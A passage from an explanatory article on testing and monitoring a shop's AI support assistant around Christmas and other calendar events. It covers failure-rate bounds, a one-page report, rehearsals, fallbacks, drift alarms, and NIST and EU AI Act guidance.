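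The assistant could therefore still fail in about 5% of conversations, which would be nearly 800 failures over the four days. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs closely approximates this upper limit on the failure rate, so it takes 300 clean runs to bring the limit down to 1% and 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. A single failure in 60 runs raises the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%.

The formula assumes independent runs. If the 60 conversations are six situations, each reworded ten times, they may provide little more evidence than six runs, and six runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%. The conversations also can't show what will happen if this Christmas differs from the ones the messages came from.

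Ordinary date arithmetic normally gives the same result every time, so one run is enough to show whether a program can add a year to 29 February 2028. Instead of repeating it 59 times, the tester should try other dates, products and time zones.

### A report on one page

The person who makes the decision may have ten minutes for it, so the report should fit on a page. Here is the shop's, with invented results:

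| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Support assistant; model version, prompt and policy files as of 6 December 2027 |
| Event window | 24–27 December 2027 |
| Places | Customers in England and British Columbia; server on universal time |
| Data | 500 messages from each of Christmas 2025 and 2026, relabelled under the current returns policy |
| Control dates | 1,000 messages from four ordinary weekends, Friday to Monday, in autumn 2026 |
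| Event result | 92% correct, at least 90.5% at 95% confidence (limit: 90%); 93% in 2025 and 91% in 2026 |
| Compared with control dates | 2 points worse, at most 3.9 at 95% confidence (limit: 4) |
| Faults that fail outright | None in 60 different conversations; a rate of up to 5% remains possible |
| Not tested | Parcel carrier's live service; messages in French; customers who telephone |
| Fallback | Fixed reply and contact form; rehearsed on 8 December |
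| Decision | Run, with staff checking every refund above $200; signed by the support manager |
| Valid until | 28 December 2027, or any change to the model, prompt or policy |

The row for untested cases is the easiest to leave blank and often the most useful. If the carrier's service fails on Christmas Eve, the people on duty will know straight away from this row that nobody has tested the assistant without that service.

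### Rehearsing, then freezing changes

A rehearsal should use the load expected in the busiest hour. The shop expects 4,000 conversations a day. If 12% of them arrive in one hour and each lasts ten minutes, about 80 will be open at once. Adding 50% in case the estimate is too low makes 120. The rehearsal should send realistic messages, because a gift return may need several database lookups while a greeting needs none. It should also include the model provider's limit on requests per minute, which can stop an assistant even when its own servers have spare capacity.

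The people who will be on duty on the live date should run the rehearsal from wherever they will be working then. If one of them can't log in from a parent's house, the team will find out on 8 December, while there is still time to fix it.

The shop then freezes the model, the prompt, the code and the holiday tables until the event is over. The freeze must start after the Christmas returns policy has been added, or the fault that made the assistant refuse valid returns will remain. Security repairs and clock changes announced late need an exception, with a short retest each time. A provider can also change a hosted model during the freeze, so somebody should run the same 50 messages every morning and compare the answers with the previous day's.

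### Who is on duty

Thin staffing on holidays may also attract attackers. In August 2021 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that serious ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, had increased on holidays and weekends. CISA's *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* describes three cases from that year. An attack going into Mother's Day weekend stopped an energy company's operations for a week. One on Memorial Day weekend halted meat production at plants in the United States and Australia, and one over the Fourth of July affected hundreds of organisations through a tool for managing computers remotely.

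Three selected attacks can't show how much the risk rises on a holiday, and the agencies gave no comparison with other days. CISA has since archived the warning. It is still plausible that, as the warning said, attackers get a head start when defenders are short-handed for several days.

The agencies recommended naming security staff to be on call and checking that a holiday wouldn't interrupt backups. That November, CISA's *Reminder for Critical Infrastructure to Stay Vigilant Against Threats During Holidays* (2021) advised organisations to list what to do and whom to contact if they were attacked.

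The contact list for an AI system should name someone who may switch it off without asking permission, someone who can withdraw its access to payments, and a deputy for each. The shop should also call the numbers on the list during the rehearsal, including the model provider's.

### A simpler fallback

A fallback is useful only if it doesn't depend on the part that has failed. A second language model from the same provider won't help if the provider is down. The shop's fallback is a fixed message that gives the correct reopening date and links to a form. Last year's figures for the same holiday may be enough to replace a demand forecast. If a classifier fails, all items can go to one queue for people to sort.

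The rule for switching to the fallback should be simple enough to follow at two in the morning. Suppose somebody reads 50 recent conversations three times a day and switches if ten or more are wrong. If the assistant's error rate is the expected 8%, the chance of at least one false alarm over the four days is about 6%. If a faulty policy has raised the rate to 25%, each check has an 84% chance of catching it. Staff should also practise switching back, since messages that arrived through the form will still need answers.

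### Telling a live model what is coming

Some systems let people tell a model about an event in advance. Smart Bidding, Google's automatic system for deciding how much to offer for an advertisement, predicts the conversion rate (the share of clicks that lead to a sale or another result the advertiser wants). Google's *Introducing seasonality adjustments for Smart Bidding* (2019) introduces a way for advertisers to correct that prediction for a planned event. An advertiser who expects a three-day sale to raise the conversion rate by 50% enters the dates and the increase. The system adjusts its prediction for those days and returns to normal afterwards.

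In a simplified example, the shop is willing to spend $20 on advertising per order. If 2% of clicks lead to an order, a click is worth 40 cents. With the announced increase, the rate is 3% and a click is worth 60 cents. If the sale disappoints and the rate stays at 2%, paying 60 cents a click costs the shop $30 per order.

Google's *About seasonality adjustments* recommends the tool for events lasting one to seven days, and says it may work less well for events longer than 14 days. Advertisers should use it only for major changes, because Smart Bidding already allows for seasonal events. An advertiser who enters an adjustment for the usual Christmas increase could therefore count it twice. Search Engine Land pointed out that the tool wasn't suitable for the Covid-19 pandemic, because it is meant for short, expected changes.

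A team that gives a live model such a hint should test both right hints and wrong ones: no increase, half the increase, and an event that ends a day early. It should also check that the hint reaches every part of the system. In Google's tool, a client account that joins a shared management account doesn't automatically receive existing adjustments.

### Drift alarms on a holiday

A drift alarm usually compares today with last week. Suppose the shop had 2,000 orders on Saturday 18 December and gets 300 on Christmas Day, which is normal for the date. An alarm that allows a 30% change from the same day last week will fire. It will fire again on New Year's Day, when the shop gets 900 orders, three times as many as on Christmas Day. After a few years of these false alarms, staff learn to ignore them.

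Many teams respond by switching the alarm off for the holiday. The table shows what three versions of the alarm would do on Christmas Day:

| Orders on 25 December | Cause | Compared with last Saturday | Switched off | Compared with a range of 240–360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | An ordinary Christmas | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| 150 | Payments fail for half the customers | Fires | Silent | Fires |
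| 600 | The system enters every order twice | Fires | Silent | Fires |

Comparing with last Saturday triggers the same alarm in all three cases, so the alarm doesn't help distinguish them. An alarm that accepts anything within the year's normal range would also miss the last row, because 600 is an ordinary number of orders.

The team can base the expected range on last year's orders. On Christmas Day 2026 the shop had 250 orders, against 900 on an ordinary day. An ordinary day in 2027 has 1,080, so the estimate for Christmas Day 2027 is 1,080 × 250 ÷ 900 = 300, and the shop allows 20% either way. For Lunar New Year, the team should match the holiday rather than the date, comparing 6 February 2027 with 17 February 2026.

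Last year's figures can also mislead because Christmas fell on a Friday in 2026 and falls on a Saturday in 2027. The 20% is a guess until the shop has records of more Christmases. Last year's figures may also include the effects of a fault. If the assistant sent 900 customers to an empty queue last Christmas, 900 transfers this year will look normal. The team should correct or mark such figures before using them.

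Forecasting software can do some of this. Cheng and colleagues use one framework for forecasting and finding anomalies, and users can add a list of their own holidays. The list has to cover past and future dates. If the shop's anniversary sale is missing, the software may well report the sale as an anomaly.

Alarms on the mix of messages have the same difficulty. One common measure, which tianpan.co recommends, is the population stability index:

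PSI = Σ (a − b) × ln(a ÷ b)

Here b is each topic's share in the reference period and a is its share now. A value above 0.1 deserves attention, and a value above 0.25 deserves an investigation. When the shop's returns rise from 5% to 30% of messages, the index is 0.52 if everything else counts as one topic. When they rise to 20%, it is 0.23, just under the level for an investigation, although the earlier reweighting estimated a loss of accuracy of nearly four points. The index also misses gift returns that the shop files with other returns. If a topic has no share in the reference period, the formula divides by zero, so testers usually give it a tiny share.

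For live traffic, tianpan.co suggests comparing each week or month with the one before, so that old seasonal patterns don't keep setting off alarms. This suits slow drift, but it will set off alarms at the start and end of most holidays. In the post's tax-season example, the quality score dropped three points and the team spent two days searching for a change that nobody had made. The model was the same, so its score on a fixed test set should have stayed about the same, and the drop presumably came from scoring live messages. A tax-season entry on the duty engineer's calendar would have been a good first clue.

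Alarms on inputs can't replace reading the answers. The post recommends scoring 1% to 10% of live requests every week, but a weekly score may arrive after a four-day event has ended. A 1% sample of the shop's traffic is also only 40 conversations a day, which leaves accuracy uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. Scoring a 10% sample daily during the event reduces that uncertainty to about three points.

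### The review afterwards

The team should hold the review in the first week of January, while people remember what they did by hand, and compare the test's prediction with the live result. If the report predicted 92% and the live sample gave 86%, the team looks for the kinds of message the test lacked and adds them to next year's set with correct answers. The team also enters each manual correction and false alarm in the calendar, with a name beside it.

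Customers may take a month or more to dispute a card payment, so the card issuer can't judge how well its fraud model worked at Thanksgiving until February or March, and it needs to schedule a second review for then. The archive should leave out customers' names but keep the prompts, forecasts and policy files as they were on the day, because nobody will be able to reconstruct them in October.

### Official guidance on dates and seasons

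NIST's 2026 document on monitoring deployed AI does not cover holidays or seasons and gives no pass marks for them. Rao and colleagues wrote it to collect problems rather than set rules, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. The most relevant problem they raise is the open question of whether time or events should decide when to monitor. They also list missing baselines, missing thresholds for corrective action, the difficulty of detecting drift, and correct answers that arrive late or never.

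The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its articles on monitoring and accuracy don't mention seasons or particular dates either. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires companies that provide high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, following a written plan. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* requires such systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make them robust. A system that works well except in the last week of December arguably doesn't perform consistently, but the article doesn't define "consistently".

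The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the accuracy rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, so many of those running at Christmas 2027 will not be covered. The regulation also replaced a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template, which the European Commission must publish by 2 September 2027. A line for calendar events would fit easily into that template.

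### Does the calendar need its own category of test?

A separate category would give known dates their own pass marks, test plan entries and owner. There are serious arguments against it.

General robustness tests might be enough. Christmas combines heavy traffic, unusual messages and missing colleagues, and a system that can handle each of these on any other day should handle them on Christmas. General tests also prepare a team for unforeseen shocks, like the pandemic in the spring of 2020, and testing specifically for Christmas leaves less time for them.

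A team with good load and outage tests should reuse them with Christmas settings, but general tests rarely cover a particular date. A tester who tries 100 dates at random has less than a 7% chance of including a 29 February. A general test also can't supply the correct answer to a question about this year's gift returns. When it does include holidays, there are too few of them for failures to show in the average.

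Engineers may object that a known date calls for a rule rather than a test. The date of Christmas is fixed, so the shop can write the returns deadline into the code instead of leaving the decision to the model. A rule is easy to read and check, and unlike a model, it doesn't need data from five past Christmases.

The shop should use a rule where one can do the job, but it still has to test it. Programmers wrote the rules that failed at Azure, in New Zealand's fuel pumps and apparently in Canada's bedside clocks. Rules also cover only the cases somebody thought of, and nobody at the shop would have written one for a customer who needs a present for a nephew by Thursday.

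The hardest objection to answer is that teams will tune their systems to the listed dates. Participants in NIST's workshops raised the general problem, Goodhart's law: a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. A team that knows the test covers Christmas and the leap day can add special cases for both and pass, even though its system still fails on Epiphany. Its report will look better every year while the system stays the same. Managers who read the report may then cut the staff on duty, which would leave customers worse off than if nobody had tested.

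Teams test some dates so that they can tune the system to them. If a team makes its system work on 29 February 2028, its customers benefit when that day comes. The risk is that the team tunes to particular messages, or takes success on the listed dates as evidence about the rest. It can measure this by having an outsider choose further dates and messages and keep them secret. If the system passes on 19 of 20 listed dates but only six of ten secret ones, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The team should then look for special cases in the code, and replace the secret dates once it has seen them.
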